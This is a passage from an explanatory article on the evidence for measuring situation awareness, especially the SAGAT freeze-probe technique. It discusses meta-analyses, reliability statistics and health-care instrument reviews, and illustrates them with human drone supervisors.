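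A correlation also assumes a straight-line relationship. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, found a curvilinear relationship between a team's awareness and its performance. In the drone example, a supervisor may need to know which drone is in trouble and where it is, while knowing more about the other nine may not help in the next sixteen seconds. A straight line would understate how much the essential facts matter.

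### Later reviews and the question of reliability

The newest meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), in the journal *Ergonomics*, pools 265 effects from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and reports a moderately positive association between awareness and task performance. This hardly contradicts Bakdash and colleagues, since researchers commonly call a correlation of about 0.3 medium. Among seven factors that might influence awareness, the type of task had the strongest association with it. Results from cockpits may therefore be a poor guide to the awareness of people who watch drones on a status board.

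*Measuring Situation Awareness* covers at least 477 individual studies and 38 measurement tools, and recommends SAGAT as current best practice. This is sensible, because no other tool has comparable evidence to support it. But the evidence it cites for SAGAT's validity, including the 85.5 per cent figure, comes largely from Endsley's reviews, so it does not independently confirm her figures. Only four of the 14 reviews reported assessing the quality of the studies they included. One found evidence from sport that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, perhaps because athletic performance depends so much on physical ability.

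The evidence on reliability is thin and inconsistent. One study that included nursing students reported Cronbach's alphas from 0.37 to 0.72. Alpha is high when people who do well on some questions also tend to do well on the others, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. A low alpha is less serious in SAGAT than in a questionnaire whose items all measure one thing, because SAGAT queries deliberately cover different things. A supervisor may know every battery level but none of the distances from the wall. Low alphas are a reason to analyse queries separately and to distrust a single total score. Someone selecting operators would need to know whether a supervisor would get similar scores in two equivalent trials, which alpha does not measure.

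Ghaderi, Esmaeili and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, applied stricter standards. They used COSMIN, a set of published criteria for judging measuring instruments, to assess 25 studies of 15 instruments for health workers. SAGAT was the only instrument with high-quality evidence that its questions were relevant to the job. The evidence that its questions covered everything important was low quality, and the evidence that people understood them was very low quality. Ghaderi and colleagues classed all 15 instruments as promising but in need of more testing, and would not recommend any as the most suitable. This verdict is much less favorable than that of *Measuring Situation Awareness*, partly because COSMIN holds each instrument to a fixed standard instead of comparing it with the alternatives.

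### How much of the evidence comes from emergencies

Endsley's overall percentages combine results from calm and urgent conditions. Random freezes rarely occur during a short emergency, so a study could count as a success based only on data from routine flying.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* now recommends leaving three to six minutes between freezes, rather than the one minute in Endsley's informal rule. At that spacing, a researcher could question an operator only once in an emergency as short as the one near Nogales.

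Some evidence comes from simulated emergencies in health care. Of the four SAGAT studies that Ghaderi and colleagues reviewed, one used cardiac life support scenarios with 43 medical students, one a deteriorating patient with 234 nursing students, and one trauma cases with 16 surgeons and trainees. The fourth tested nurse anaesthetists during a simulated induction of general anaesthesia. But none of the 25 studies in the review tested the responsiveness of SAGAT or any other instrument, meaning its ability to detect change over time. Researchers need a responsive instrument to measure whether a supervisor loses track of her drones when one fails.

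Stress experiments can also inflate SAGAT's apparent sensitivity when it is measured by counting detected differences. If stressed supervisors score lower on SAGAT than calm ones, as theory predicts, the experiment counts as a detection. But stress could lower their scores by impairing recall alone, without reducing their situation awareness.

*Measurement of Team Situation Awareness in Low Experience Level Aviators* (Prince, Ellis and colleagues, 2007) examined whether awareness in one flight predicts performance in another. Forty-one two-person crews of inexperienced military aviators flew one scenario in a simple trainer and a different one in a full-mission simulator. In the trainer, they answered questions about the flight, much as in SAGAT. In the full-mission simulator, an instructor and observers rated their awareness. The crews' answers correlated at 0.41 with their performance in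 the full-mission simulator.

The two scores came from separate flights, so a crew having a good day in the simulator would not also raise its questionnaire score. But with 41 crews, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.64, which includes the average of 0.26. Prince and colleagues' design could help an employer predict which drone supervisors will cope best with a fault, but it can't show what they would know during the fault, because they would have answered the questions on a different flight.
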